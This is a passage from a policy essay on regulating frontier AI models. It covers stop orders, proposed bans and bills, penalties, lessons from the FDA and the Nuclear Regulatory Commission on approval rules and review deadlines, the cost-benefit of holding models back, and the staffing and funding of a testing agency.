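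To enforce a stop order, officials must know where the copies of a model are and what is running on the developer's chips. A company could appear to comply by switching off the service for customers while its engineers keep using the model or train a new one on its output. To prevent this, the bill extends an order to modified versions and to later models trained substantially on the original's output, unless the secretary decides otherwise. The order also binds affiliates, successors and anyone who knowingly helps. But an unrelated company can keep using weights it has already downloaded or a model it has already trained on the output.

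The bill also makes this procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. That protects developers from improvised orders like the one in June, though a future secretary might justify an export restriction on other grounds, such as foreign espionage. But if the emergency power is narrower than the tools it replaces, the government ends up with less authority than before. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, made a similar complaint that a leaked draft Anthropic had circulated to lawmakers would arguably make it legally harder than it is today to keep a dangerous model off the market. A legislature should make a new power exclusive only if it covers every case the old ones did.

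A stop order is also a bad substitute for milder powers. If an agency can only collect reports and recommend repairs until a catastrophe is imminent, it has no good response to a careless developer whose models have not yet done much damage. Officials will either leave the fault uncorrected or exaggerate the danger to justify an order. Most regulators spend their time requiring corrections, but the July text covers this power least.

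### Prohibition

A ban does not require case-by-case evidence of danger, because the legislature has already judged the danger. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with listed "precursor" traits. It would also pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. Supporters can argue that an agency that waits for proof of danger may get it too late, and that officials who meet developers every week will find it hard to refuse them.

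A ban on superintelligence depends on how the law defines it. The term usually means AI that is better than people at nearly every mental task, but an inspector needs something to measure in a model that is still in training. If the law lists narrow traits, a developer can stop just short of them or divide the abilities among several models that work together, while broad traits would prohibit useful products already on sale. Reason, a libertarian magazine, made the second objection in a November headline, *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI...*. A ban is easiest to defend when it covers a specific act that officials can observe, such as giving a model control of nuclear weapons.

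### The proposals compared

These proposals cover nearly the whole range of powers:

| Measure | Status in December 2026 | Whom or what it covers | Who checks | Strongest order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14409 | In force since June | Models the National Security Agency's director selects after hacking tests | Federal officials, if the developer agrees | None |
| OpenAI's blueprint | A company's proposal | The most capable frontier models | CAISI, plus assessors it certifies | None: CAISI recommends repairs |
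| FRONTIER Act, revised | House bill | In the July text, three tiers above 10²⁶ operations | Licensed private verifiers | Block a dangerous model; in July, for 45 days and then 90 at a time |
| MONITOR Act | Senate bill | Advanced AI models | Private verifiers | Refuse permission to release |
| SAFE AI Act | Bipartisan House discussion draft | Frontier models, including in internal use | Government evaluators inside the companies | Block a release or halt a model |
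| Sanders-Casar bill | Bill in Congress | Superintelligence and systems with "precursor" traits | A new Department of Artificial Intelligence | Prohibition, with a pause on advanced development |
| EU AI Act | In force, with fines since August | General-purpose models on the EU market, with stricter duties usually above 10²⁵ operations | The developer, whose model the AI Office can also evaluate | Restrict, withdraw or recall a model |

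The June order binds the government more than the industry. Roll Call's *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI* (2026) reports that the order also calls for binding directives on defending federal computer systems and for an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse that companies may join. Those steps could reduce the damage from a model capable of hacking, but they don't give anyone the authority to prevent such a model's release.

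The SAFE AI Act is the most demanding of the three bills Hashim and colleagues compare. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) presented it on 19 November, and Celeste Maloy is its only Republican sponsor. The bill would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties, which would raise *s*, the share of damage a developer bears. It would also let the testing centre set pacing rules. The emergency power would take effect almost immediately, but most other provisions would take effect after 18 months.

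Its use of government evaluators lets officials who have tested a model themselves explain to the commerce secretary or a judge why it is dangerous, instead of having to trust a private verifier's report. But the government must find enough people able to do the work. The FRONTIER and MONITOR bills depend less on federal hiring, so they may be easier to put into practice.

Under the EU's AI Act, the Commission can also require documents, order repairs, and fine developers that refuse. But the Act focuses on models that a company places on the market, so most of it would probably not apply to Cedar, which has no product. The Commission can keep a model away from European customers, but it has no practical way to stop an American company from training one in Texas.

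### Penalties

An order is only as strong as the cost of ignoring it. Under the July text, most offences carry a fine of up to $1 million a day, and defying a stop order up to $10 million a day. Failing to register has its own fine of $10,000 a day. The EU's maximum for developers of general-purpose models is 3 per cent of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is greater. For a single breach lasting 30 days, the largest possible fines would be:

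| Offence | Fine | Developer with $40 billion a year | Developer with $100 million a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not registering (FRONTIER) | $300,000 | 0.00075% of revenue | 0.3% of revenue |
| Most other offences (FRONTIER) | $30 million | 0.075% | 30% |
| Defying a stop order (FRONTIER) | $300 million | 0.75% | 300% |
| EU maximum | 3% of revenue or €15 million | 3%, or $1.2 billion | €15 million |

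The American fines would ruin the small developer but barely affect the large one. They grow for as long as a breach lasts, and fines for several breaches can accumulate at once, whereas the EU fine is capped. But a single fine on the large developer would reach the EU maximum only after it had defied a stop order for 120 days, or committed an ordinary offence for more than three years.

A developer will also compare the fine with what it gains by disobeying. A developer with revenue of $40 billion a year takes in about $110 million a day. If a stopped model brings in a quarter of that, obeying the order costs about $27 million a day in lost sales, while defying it costs $10 million in fines. Defiance would be profitable if the fine were the only penalty. For less visible offences, the developer will also consider its chances of being caught. If it expects officials to detect one breach in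 ten, a $30 million fine deters it only as much as a certain fine of $3 million.

The FRONTIER Act backs stop orders with stronger deterrents than the fine. The attorney general can ask a court to enforce the order without proving irreparable harm, and a person who wilfully breaks it faces up to ten years in prison. The threat of prison is likely to deter executives who might treat a fine as a business expense. The size of the fine matters more for ordinary offences, such as withholding records from a verifier, because they have no criminal penalty.

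Congress could set the daily maximum at a fixed sum or a share of the developer's daily revenue, whichever is greater. At a quarter of daily revenue, the large developer's maximum would be about $27 million a day. Cedar has no revenue, so only the fixed sum would apply. For a company like that, the statute could use a share of annual spending on AI development instead. Three per cent of Cedar's $4 billion a year is $120 million.

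## Setting the burden of proof and the time limit for approval

An agency that can hold back a model still needs a rule for cases in which nobody can tell whether the model is safe. The side with the burden of proof loses these cases. Pre-release approval puts the burden on the developer, so the model stays off the market, while a stop order puts it on the agency, so the model stays in use. A time limit determines what happens if the agency has not finished its review. Evidence about a new frontier model is usually limited, so these two rules will decide many cases.

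The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves new medicines, and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) have long records of making such decisions. Critics have accused each of causing more deaths than it prevented.

### Wrongful approval and wrongful delay

An agency can err by approving something harmful or by delaying something useful. Suppose, with invented figures, that a new heart drug would save 1,000 lives a year, but has a 5 per cent chance of a hidden defect that would kill 5,000 people. Another year of trials would find the defect. The extra year would prevent 250 expected deaths, but about 1,000 people would die without the drug in the meantime, so the public is better off if the agency approves it now.

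The official who decides has reasons to wait anyway. If the official approves the drug and the defect is real, 5,000 people will die, their families will know what killed them, and the official's signature will be on the approval. If the official waits, 1,000 people will die of heart disease, much as people did the year before, and their families won't learn that a drug awaiting approval would have helped.

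Alexander Schmidt, who ran the FDA in the mid-1970s, said that Congress had held so many hearings criticising drug approvals that the agency could not count them. He could not find a single hearing in the FDA's history about a failure to approve a drug. *The Politics of Policy Analysis* (Seidman, 1977), which quotes him, also reports that the FDA approved no new cardiovascular drugs between 1968 and 1972. According to FDA staff, one official who could block them distrusted the companies and thought doctors already had enough drugs.

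Regulators also face pressure to approve products. The consumer advocate Ralph Nader told the Senate that industry had a thousand times more influence on the FDA than consumer groups did. Delay may also be easier to see in AI than in medicine, since developers announce their models and customers complain within hours if one disappears, as they could when Anthropic shut off Mythos and Fable in June 2026. An AI agency might therefore lean towards approving too much, especially if the harm it fears has never happened.

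### How the FDA gained its powers

Until 1938 the FDA could act against a medicine only after it was on sale. In 1937 the S. E. Massengill Company sold sulfanilamide, an early antibacterial drug, dissolved in diethylene glycol, a sweet-tasting poison. The law did not require a toxicity test and the company did not run one. More than 100 people died. The FDA put almost all of its 239 inspectors and chemists on the search and recovered all but about six of the 240 gallons. It could seize the product only because the label said "elixir", which wrongly implied that it contained alcohol.

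Congress had already settled most of its disagreements about a new drug law, but *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death* (Ballentine, 1981) describes the bill as stalled until the Elixir Sulfanilamide deaths. The Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938 required companies to submit evidence that a new drug was safe. *Elixirs, diluents, and the passage of the 1938 Federal Food, Drug and Cosmetic Act* credits the law with changing the FDA from a policing agency that confiscated bad medicines into one that evaluated new ones. The default still favoured the company, because it could start selling the drug after 60 days unless the FDA objected.

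Because of that default, the American market nearly got thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe limb defects in thousands of babies, mostly in Europe. When the William S. Merrell Company applied to sell it in 1960, the FDA's reviewer, Frances Kelsey, thought the evidence inadequate. She repeatedly told the company that its application was incomplete, which restarted the clock and kept the drug from being approved automatically. She was still asking questions when doctors abroad linked the drug to birth defects in late 1961.

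Thalidomide reached Americans anyway, because the law barely regulated experimental use. Seidman reports that about 1,200 doctors received more than 2.5 million tablets and gave the drug to about 20,000 patients, many of whom did not know it was experimental. Ten American women who took these tablets in early pregnancy had babies with deformities.

The 1962 drug amendments changed both rules. Companies now needed the FDA's permission before testing a drug on people, and the drug stayed off the market until the FDA approved it, however long that took. Congress also required companies to prove a drug's efficacy, meaning that it does what they claim, through "adequate and well-controlled investigations". Companies had to submit much more evidence as a result. Parke-Davis, for example, submitted 27 pages for a drug in 1938, 430 for another in 1958, and about 72,000, in 167 volumes, for an anaesthetic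 in 1968.

The drug researchers William Kennedy and Lionel Edwards, quoted by the Cato Institute (2024), think these rules would not have caught thalidomide, because laboratories seldom used the strain of rodent that would have revealed the damage and trials were too small to detect a rare birth defect. Their case is good for the approval rules, but the controls on experimental use did address what had happened in the United States. The efficacy rule mostly addressed a different problem, overpriced drugs of doubtful value, which Senator Estes Kefauver had been investigating since 1959. Legislators may use the votes a disaster gives them to pass measures that would not have prevented it.

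### What the efficacy rule cost

The economist Sam Peltzman made the best-known attempt to measure the effect of the 1962 law. Peltzman (1973), in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, started by forecasting how many new chemical entities, drugs whose active ingredient nobody had sold before, companies would have introduced without it. He assumed that they want a larger stock of drugs as the market grows, and that each year they close part of the gap:

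*new drugs this year = k × (drugs companies want on the market − drugs already there)*

He used prescriptions and spending on doctors to estimate how many new drugs companies wanted to introduce. He fitted the model to data from 1948 to 1962 and got a *k* of about two-thirds. The model followed the main rises and falls in that period, including a steep fall just before the law passed. It predicted about 41 new drugs a year after 1962, close to the 41.5 a year that companies had introduced between 1951 and 1962. Between 1963 and 1970, they introduced only 16.1 a year.

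The fall in new drugs could have been beneficial if the missing drugs were useless. Peltzman reasoned that if advertising had fooled doctors before 1962, they would have prescribed a new drug eagerly at first and less often once they learned how well it worked. But demand for new drugs barely declined over their first four years. He estimated that a year's new drugs gave patients $43 million of benefit in their first year on sale, while patients wasted only $0.4 million because of exaggerated claims. Over the life of the drugs, the law cost consumers a net $330 million to $400 million a year, equivalent to a tax of 5 to 10 per cent on prescriptions.

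He then checked whether experts saw an improvement that ordinary doctors had missed. California's public assistance programme covered 43 per cent of the drugs introduced between 1946 and 1962, but only 29 per cent of those introduced between 1964 and 1970. If the FDA had been screening out worthless drugs, the programme should have covered a larger share of the newer group.

These figures leave out safety, which Peltzman treated separately and more tentatively. According to Reason's 1973 summary of that part, delaying a major advance, such as streptomycin for tuberculosis, might cost about $1 billion, and such a loss was at least as likely as a $100 million gain from preventing a disaster like thalidomide.

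At Senate hearings in 1973, the FDA answered that the relevant measure was the number of important new drugs, which had stayed stable. Peltzman replied that the choice of "important" drugs was subjective and that another version of the FDA's own list showed a decline. An FDA official also testified that Americans lacked no significant drug known to be safe and effective. Seidman pointed out that this was nearly a tautology, because the FDA decided what counted as known. The following year, the head of the FDA's drugs bureau retracted the agency's earlier statements on the subject.

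A better objection is that Peltzman blamed the law for the entire gap between his forecast and what happened. Thalidomide might have made doctors and companies more cautious without any new law, and chemists might have run short of easy discoveries. *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation* (Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas, 1978) used Britain as a comparison to separate these causes. Britain had a similar drug industry and had suffered directly from thalidomide, but did not require proof of efficacy until 1971.

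Between 1960–61 and 1966–70, the number of new drugs discovered per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States and threefold in Britain. Grabowski and his colleagues took the British decline as the effect of everything except regulation. They estimated that American regulation had multiplied the cost of a new drug by 1.8 to 2.3, which was more than a third of the total increase. They considered the estimate conservative because British companies also had to satisfy the FDA to sell in America.

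Peltzman's finding that patients had wasted almost nothing on ineffective drugs also looks doubtful. The 1962 law required the FDA to reassess drugs it had approved since 1938, and it eventually judged about 1,050 of some 3,400 products to be ineffective. Many were combinations of older drugs, which fell outside Peltzman's main sample of new chemicals, but doctors had been prescribing them. Stable demand is weak evidence that a drug works, because most patients recover from most illnesses and a doctor can prescribe a worthless drug for years without noticing.

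Comparisons between countries can mislead too. The pharmacologist William Wardell found that many useful drugs were sold in Britain but not in the United States, and concluded that American caution had done more harm than good. Critics of the FDA cited practolol, a heart drug, as one example. British doctors then discovered that it damaged some patients' eyes, and the manufacturer withdrew it from general use in the mid-1970s.

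The 1962 law thus made new drugs much more expensive to develop, though whether patients were worse off overall is uncertain. An AI agency can avoid much of this cost by leaving out the efficacy rule. Unlike a patient, who may never know whether a drug worked, a programmer finds out within days whether a model writes good code. The agency would have to consider a model's usefulness only when weighing it against a serious danger.

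### Review deadlines and user fees

Delay became more visible in the 1980s, when people with AIDS organised to demand faster access to experimental drugs. In October 1988 protesters besieged the FDA's headquarters. In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge companies fees to hire more reviewers, and in return the agency accepted target dates for its decisions. By 2008 it aimed to decide on 90 per cent of new drugs within ten months, or six for priority drugs. The average review fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*. If the FDA misses a target, the drug is not automatically approved, as it would have been before 1962, but companies can complain to Congress when the fees come up for renewal.

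*Assessing the Safety and Efficacy of the FDA*, an economic study of the 1992 law and its renewal, estimated that faster access to drugs was worth $5 billion to $19 billion to consumers, or $18 billion to $31 billion when companies' profits are included. It put the health benefit at 180,000 to 310,000 life-years, and the loss from drugs that companies later withdrew for safety reasons at an extreme upper limit of 56,000 life-years. Both life-year estimates rest on strong assumptions, but few other studies measure the harm from wrongful approval and wrongful delay in the same units.

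Deadlines can also make reviewers hurry. In *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems*, Daniel Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn (2008) found that the FDA approved unusually many drugs in the two months before a deadline. These drugs were more likely to receive severe new warnings than drugs approved at other times. Their odds of being withdrawn later for safety reasons were also about five times as high, though withdrawals are rare and the estimate was imprecise. According to Psychiatric Times, Carpenter and his colleagues argued that more staff could speed up reviews as much as deadlines do, without the added risk.

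Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli, economists at the FDA, disputed this in *Time Enough for Safety*, a comment on a follow-up study by Carpenter. They said the data contained clear errors and the analysis left out obvious other causes. After correcting both, they found that the link between deadlines and safety problems was neither robust nor statistically significant. They had an interest in defending their agency, but their objection is reasonable, because a difficult drug may both take longer to review and turn out to be more dangerous. Carpenter's result is best taken as a warning sign to look for in any agency with deadlines, rather than as proof that deadlines cause harm.

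The review of Covid-19 vaccines showed how fast a well-staffed regulator can be. In December 2020 the FDA authorised the first one three weeks after Pfizer and BioNTech applied, based on a trial with more than 40,000 participants. In *Peltzman Revisited* (2021), the economist Casey Mulligan calculated that accelerated approval had unprecedented net benefits. The FDA used an emergency standard that requires less evidence than full approval, but much of the time saved came from reviewing data as they arrived and letting manufacturers start production early.

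### Evidence that companies would not otherwise produce

Before 1962, much of the evidence in drug applications was doctors' testimonials. A controlled trial, which compares patients who get the drug with similar patients who don't, was expensive and might show that the drug didn't work. A company that paid for one gained little if its rivals could rely on testimonials, since doctors had no time to judge the quality of every study. Once every company needed trials to enter the market, careful testing was no longer a competitive disadvantage. Seidman notes that drug manufacturers made broader claims and disclosed fewer hazards in Latin America, where the rules were looser, than in the United States.

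Doctors learned from drug trials which treatments worked and at what dose, and other researchers could build on the results. A count of new drugs leaves out this considerable benefit. A frontier AI developer that pays for two months of outside testing may similarly lose customers to a rival that does not.

However, companies will produce whatever evidence the agency asks for, even if it measures the wrong thing. In the 1980s the FDA approved two drugs, encainide and flecainide, because they suppressed irregular heartbeats, which doctors associated with sudden death after a heart attack. A government-funded trial then tested them in heart attack survivors with irregular heartbeats and found in 1989 that patients on the drugs died at more than twice the rate of those on a placebo. Similarly, an AI model could refuse every dangerous request in a standard test and still give dangerous help to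 a determined attacker.

### Did the Nuclear Regulatory Commission stop nuclear power?

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) makes the applicant prove safety, charges it by the hour for reviewers' time, and for most of its history had no binding deadline. Critics hold the NRC responsible for the decline of American nuclear power. It opened in 1975, but no reactor went through its whole licensing process and then produced power until Vogtle 3 in Georgia in 2023. NuScale, a company designing small reactors, spent about $500 million to get its first design through review.

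After the accident at Three Mile Island in March 1979, the NRC issued no full-power licences until August 1980. It also ordered changes to control rooms, equipment and training, including at plants that were half built. Companies had to tear out finished work while paying very high interest on their loans. The critics add that building fewer reactors meant burning more coal. *Mortality risk from United States coal electricity generation* (Henneman et al., 2023) attributed 460,000 American deaths between 1999 and 2020 to fine particles from coal plants. More reactors would have prevented some of those deaths, which were never the subject of a hearing.

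But the timing does not fit the claim well. Utilities began cancelling reactors in large numbers in the mid-1970s, when growth in electricity demand slowed, and they completed none of the reactors they ordered between 1974 and the Three Mile Island accident. In the decade after the licensing pause, the NRC allowed more than 40 reactors to start up.

Construction costs had also been rising before the Three Mile Island accident. *Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors* (Jessica Lovering, Arthur Yip and Ted Nordhaus, 2016) compares overnight costs, which exclude interest, for 349 reactors in seven countries. For American reactors begun between 1967 and 1972 and finished before the accident, these costs nearly tripled. Safety rules were already tightening in those years, so regulation may still have been part of the cause. In South Korea, which built similar plants repeatedly,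 costs fell.

Jonathan Koomey, Nathan Hultman and Arnulf Grubler objected that overnight costs hide the cost of delay because they exclude interest, one of the main expenses of a late project. Much of the harm from slow licensing comes from added interest, so the comparison between countries is better evidence that costs need not rise than of how much the NRC contributed to the rise.

*Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction* (Eash-Gates et al., 2020) breaks down the cost of building American nuclear plants by component. More than half of the rise between 1976 and 1987 came from items such as engineering and the supervision of labour, rather than from the reactor's hardware. The cost of containment buildings more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, only partly because of safety rules. Workers on recent projects were as little as one-thirteenth as productive as the industry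 had expected. Even with this breakdown, the effects of regulation and bad management are hard to separate, because new safety rules also create work for engineers and supervisors.

Later cases suggest that approval was not the main obstacle. Between 2012 and 2018 the NRC licensed 14 large reactors, and companies finished only the two at Vogtle. Those two cost more than $30 billion, over twice the original estimate, and most of the overrun came after the NRC issued the licence. NuScale already had an approved design when its first customers, a group of utilities in Utah and neighbouring states, cancelled their project in 2023 after the expected price of its electricity rose by more than half.

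The NRC clearly made reactors more expensive and probably prevented some that would have been worth building. Cheap gas, slow growth in demand and poor construction management would have prevented most of the others even without the NRC. The most avoidable damage came from changing requirements after construction had started, because a strict rule that a company knows about in advance costs it much less than a moderate one introduced halfway through.

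Congress and the president have since tried to speed up licensing. The ADVANCE Act of 2024 told the NRC to rewrite its mission statement so that the agency would not unnecessarily limit the use of nuclear energy. The Act also cut fees for advanced reactors and set a 25-month limit for reviewing an already approved design at or next to an existing plant. Trump's order of May 2025 set a tighter limit of 18 months. If the NRC misses that limit, it has to finish the review at its own expense, because the order caps the fees it can collect, but the reactor does not get its licence by default.

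Reviews have become faster. The NRC approved NuScale's larger design in May 2025, within two years of accepting the application. It had planned to spend 27 months reviewing a reactor that TerraPower wants to build in Wyoming, but staff finished the safety evaluation in about 18 months, and the commission granted a construction permit in March 2026. The order did little to speed up either review, because Trump signed it six days before NuScale's approval and a year into the TerraPower review. Neither design has produced any power yet, so there are no operating safety records by which to judge the faster reviews.

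### Approving models that keep changing

In May 2023 OpenAI's Sam Altman asked a Senate subcommittee for an agency that would license AI projects above a certain scale. OpenAI's 2026 blueprint does not include such a licence. *Certified Safe* (2024), which argues for approval regulation of frontier AI, still recommends much groundwork first. The main difficulties are that no reliable safety test exists and that developers change models after release.

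The FDA handles AI well enough when the use is narrow. *Certified Safe* notes that by May 2024 the agency had approved more than 800 medical devices that use AI. Officials can test a program that looks for tumours on X-rays for which doctors already know the diagnosis. A frontier model has many uses, and officials have no comparable set of correct answers to test it against. If a statute simply required developers to prove that their models were safe, officials would either approve nothing or accept test results that prove little.

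A developer can, however, prove that it has taken specific steps. The statute could require it to submit the results of tests the agency specifies, let outsiders attack the model's safeguards for a set number of hours, and explain in writing why the remaining faults are tolerable. The developer would bear the burden of producing this evidence, and once the file was complete, the agency would have to identify a specific danger to justify a longer hold. This division suits a young science because each side has to prove only what it can know.

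The standard should also be public. After the government restricted Anthropic's models in June, Londoño (2026) complained in *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI* that nobody knew what had made them too dangerous to release or what would make them safe enough. Londoño opposes an "FDA for AI" but concedes that a formal process would at least bring technical reasons, some predictability and oversight by Congress. Even a formal agency can announce changes too informally. RAPS, an association of regulatory professionals, reported that Representative Diana DeGette criticized the FDA for announcing a new priority pathway in a list of frequently asked questions. She said companies could not change long-running studies on that basis, and that different review divisions might apply the pathway differently.

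A medicine's active ingredient stays the same after approval, but a developer may retrain an AI model every few weeks, connect it to new tools or let it work for longer without supervision. Requiring full approval for every change would overwhelm the agency, but a single approval at launch would soon be out of date. In 2022, Congress addressed this problem for medical devices by allowing manufacturers to submit a plan to the FDA describing the changes they expect to make and the tests they will run on each one. Once the FDA has approved the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application.

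For frontier models, the plan could allow ordinary fixes but require a new review when a change might add dangerous abilities. Examples include using much more computing power for further training and letting the model run code on outside systems. The agency, rather than the developer, should decide which changes trigger a review.

The agency could also grant approval in stages. Drug companies test a medicine on a few dozen people, then a few hundred, then thousands. A developer could likewise start with 1,000 vetted customers and expand if it finds no serious misuse in its logs. In the 1970s, Wardell similarly recommended releasing drugs earlier and monitoring them more closely afterwards. Staged release will catch common faults but is much less useful against a rare catastrophe, because 1,000 vetted customers probably do not include a terrorist.

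### When a hold is worth its cost

Suppose an agency is considering whether to hold a model for 60 days, and that each day costs the public $100 million in lost benefits. All the figures here are invented. The hold costs $6 billion. If the harm it might prevent is $1 trillion, it pays for itself once it lowers the probability of that harm by 0.6 percentage points, for example from 1 per cent to 0.4 per cent. In symbols, with *D* for the number of days, *b* for the benefit lost each day and *H* for the damage:

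*break-even reduction in probability = D × b ÷ H*

The answer is very sensitive to the inputs:

| Length of hold | Benefit lost per day | Possible harm | Total cost of hold | Break-even reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 days | $100 million | $1 trillion | $6 billion | 0.6 percentage points |
| 14 days | $100 million | $1 trillion | $1.4 billion | 0.14 points |
| 365 days | $100 million | $1 trillion | $36.5 billion | 3.65 points |
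| 60 days | $20 million | $1 trillion | $1.2 billion | 0.12 points |
| 60 days | $500 million | $1 trillion | $30 billion | 3 points |
| 60 days | $100 million | $100 billion | $6 billion | 6 points |
| 60 days | $100 million | $10 trillion | $6 billion | 0.06 points |

The daily loss is only the value of the new model's improvement over the previous one, which users still have. The agency can reduce this loss further by letting hospitals, banks and software companies use the new model during the hold to repair their own systems.

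Holding back a model makes people safer only if someone finds a fault and fixes it. The reduction in the probability of harm is therefore the product of three chances: that the model has a fault that would cause the harm, that testers find it during the hold, and that the repair works. If these are 2 per cent, 50 per cent and 80 per cent, the hold lowers the probability of harm by 0.8 percentage points and prevents $8 billion of expected damage at a cost of $6 billion. If testers had only a 20 per cent chance of finding the fault, the hold would prevent $3.2 billion of expected damage, and the public would lose by waiting.

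So immature tests are a reason for shorter holds as well as for caution. An agency with poor tests gains more from improving them than from holding models longer. It also gains from holding some models longer than others. Suppose it checks every model for 14 days and holds only the most worrying tenth for another 46. The average cost drops to $1.86 billion per model. If the short check catches 90% of the models with the fault, and the long hold works as before, the policy prevents $7.2 billion of expected damage per model. The net gain is about $5.3 billion, compared with $2 billion from holding every model for 60 days.

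The formula can show the assumptions behind a decision, but it cannot settle the decision, because nobody knows the chance of a trillion-dollar accident to within a factor of ten. An official who orders the 60-day hold based on these figures is claiming that it will lower the risk by at least 0.6 points, and should be able to say which tests will do that. A developer that calls the hold wasteful is claiming that the reduction will be smaller, and should have to explain why.

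### What should happen when time runs out

The default at the deadline should depend on whether anyone can undo the release:

| Decision | If the agency has not decided in time |
|---|---|
| Change covered by an approved plan | The developer goes ahead and reports the change |
| New model that stays on the developer's servers | The developer may release it to a limited group, and the agency can still stop it |
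| Publication of a model's weights | The developer may not publish until the agency decides, but can ask a court to order a decision |

The first two defaults protect developers from a slow or understaffed agency. The risk is modest because the developer can withdraw the model, but a mistake is permanent once the developer has published the weights. The second default would still be too generous for a model that showed a dangerous ability in the short check. The statute should let the agency extend the hold on such a model once, with written reasons, before the developer can release it to anyone.

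The agency also needs rules for pausing the review deadline. Kelsey kept thalidomide off the market by repeatedly declaring the application incomplete, but an official could use the same method to punish a company. The statute could require the agency to list everything missing from an application within a week of receiving it, and allow later pauses only for new evidence or a developer's failure to answer. The agency should publish each pause and its reason once the review is over.

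Records can show whether the agency is approving models too hastily or too slowly. If approvals cluster in the last days before a deadline, and those models need more emergency repairs than others, reviewers are probably running out of time. If models have been on sale for months in countries with competent testers and have done no serious harm there, the agency is probably too slow. However, the harms of the heart drug practolol emerged only after years of use, which is a reason to wait before drawing that conclusion. Legislators could ask for both sets of figures every year and hold a hearing on the longest delay as well as the worst approval.

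## Staffing and funding the agency and choosing who inspects

An agency can meet a 14-day review limit only if it has people who can find a serious fault in that time. Few people can, and most of them work for developers, which pay far more than governments do. A legislature can spend more on government testers, license private assessors, or let developers' own employees do some of the checking for the agency. Other industries have tried all three, and the results depended heavily on who chose the inspectors, who paid them, and whether anyone repeated their work.

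### What the existing bodies can afford

CAISSI had about $15 million in the fiscal year that ended in September 2026. According to the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, $10 million came from Congress and the rest was half of a $10 million loan from a federal technology fund. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* also reports $10 million from Congress that year, and the same amount in each of the two previous years. The loan covered only fiscal 2025 and 2026, which may be why ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026) put the budget at $10 million a year in November. The administration has asked Congress for $27 million for fiscal 2027.

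The UK AI Security Institute has almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff, according to Transformer. ABC News reports that the British budget is eight times as large, but it doesn't count CAISI's loan. Both comparisons imply that Britain spends $80 million to $90 million a year.

The EU AI Office has 145 staff in six teams, a Commission official told Soares for *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (2026). Its safety team has 38 people and its regulation and compliance team has 34, so about half the office works on other things. The Commission has proposed 38 more posts for enforcement, subject to the EU's 2027 budget.

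The Institute for Progress assumes a salary of $195,200 for each employee and a full cost of about $350,000. It adds 10 per cent for overheads, then 10 per cent of the new total for outside contracts and 8 per cent for computing. Each post therefore costs about $454,000 a year:

*staff = budget ÷ ($350,000 × 1.10 × 1.18)*

| Yearly budget | Source of the figure | Staff it would pay for |
|---|---|---|
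| $10 million | What Congress gave CAISI in fiscal 2026 | 22 |
| $15 million | The same, plus the loan | 33 |
| $20 million | AI Security and Innovation Act | 44 |
| $27 million | Administration's request for 2027 | 59 |
| $84 million | Institute for Progress's estimate of what CAISI needs | 185 |
| $100 million | Great American AI Act draft | 220 |

These numbers are rough because the formula overstates the cost of administrators and understates the cost of senior researchers. *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* (Federation of American Scientists, 2025) gives similar figures of 80 to 150 technical staff and $67 million to $155 million a year.

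The workload is heavy for a body of 33 people. OpenAI went from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 within a few months in 2026. If six developers each released a major model every quarter, the agency would have to check 24 models a year. If ten testers checked each model for 14 calendar days, and a tenth of the models needed another 46, the checks would take about 3,200 working days, or a year's work for 15 people. But releases bunch together when developers respond to one another's launches, and four in the same fortnight would need 40 testers.

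The 15 would also have no time to write new tests, confirm repairs or look at unreleased models. The Institute for Progress expects developing tests and standards to cost $24.6 million a year, and running the tests and monitoring the field to cost $13.7 million. AI agents can do some of this work, but the agency should avoid relying on a developer's own model to judge that developer.

### Pay and sources of money

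The ordinary federal pay scale in Washington tops out at $195,200. The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's stock awards alone averaged about $1.5 million per employee in 2025. Michael Kratsios, the White House science director, told a House committee in July that the government should recruit talented people for "tours of duty". The draft Great American AI Act would let CAISI pay critical experts above the federal scale, according to *Frequently Asked Questions Great American AI Act (discussion draft)* from Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office.

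Governments will not match developers' pay, but they may not have to. The British institute has advertised technical posts at up to about £145,000 and still attracts strong researchers, who get early access to models from several developers and a chance to influence policy. Higher pay probably matters most for a few senior people whom others want to work with.

Taxpayers or developers could fund the agency. Yearly appropriations keep it independent of the industry, but Congress can underfund it without voting to weaken the rules. Fees from developers are steadier but can make the agency too eager to please them. The Office of Thrift Supervision, which regulated American savings banks, got its funding from fees on those banks. Washington Mutual alone paid 12 to 15 per cent of the office's revenue. Lenders could also change regulators by changing their charter, as the mortgage lender Countrywide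 did when it switched to the office in 2007. Washington Mutual failed in 2008, and Congress voted to abolish the office in 2010.

A levy set by statute avoids most of this problem, because a developer cannot withhold it or take it to another regulator. If six developers each spent $30 billion a year on AI (an invented figure), a levy of 0.05 per cent would raise $90 million, enough for the Institute for Progress's larger version of CAISI. Nguyen and colleagues would let industry money pay for shared testing tools but not for writing the standards. A legislature could apply that division by spending the levy on inspections and tax revenue on standards.

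### Government testers

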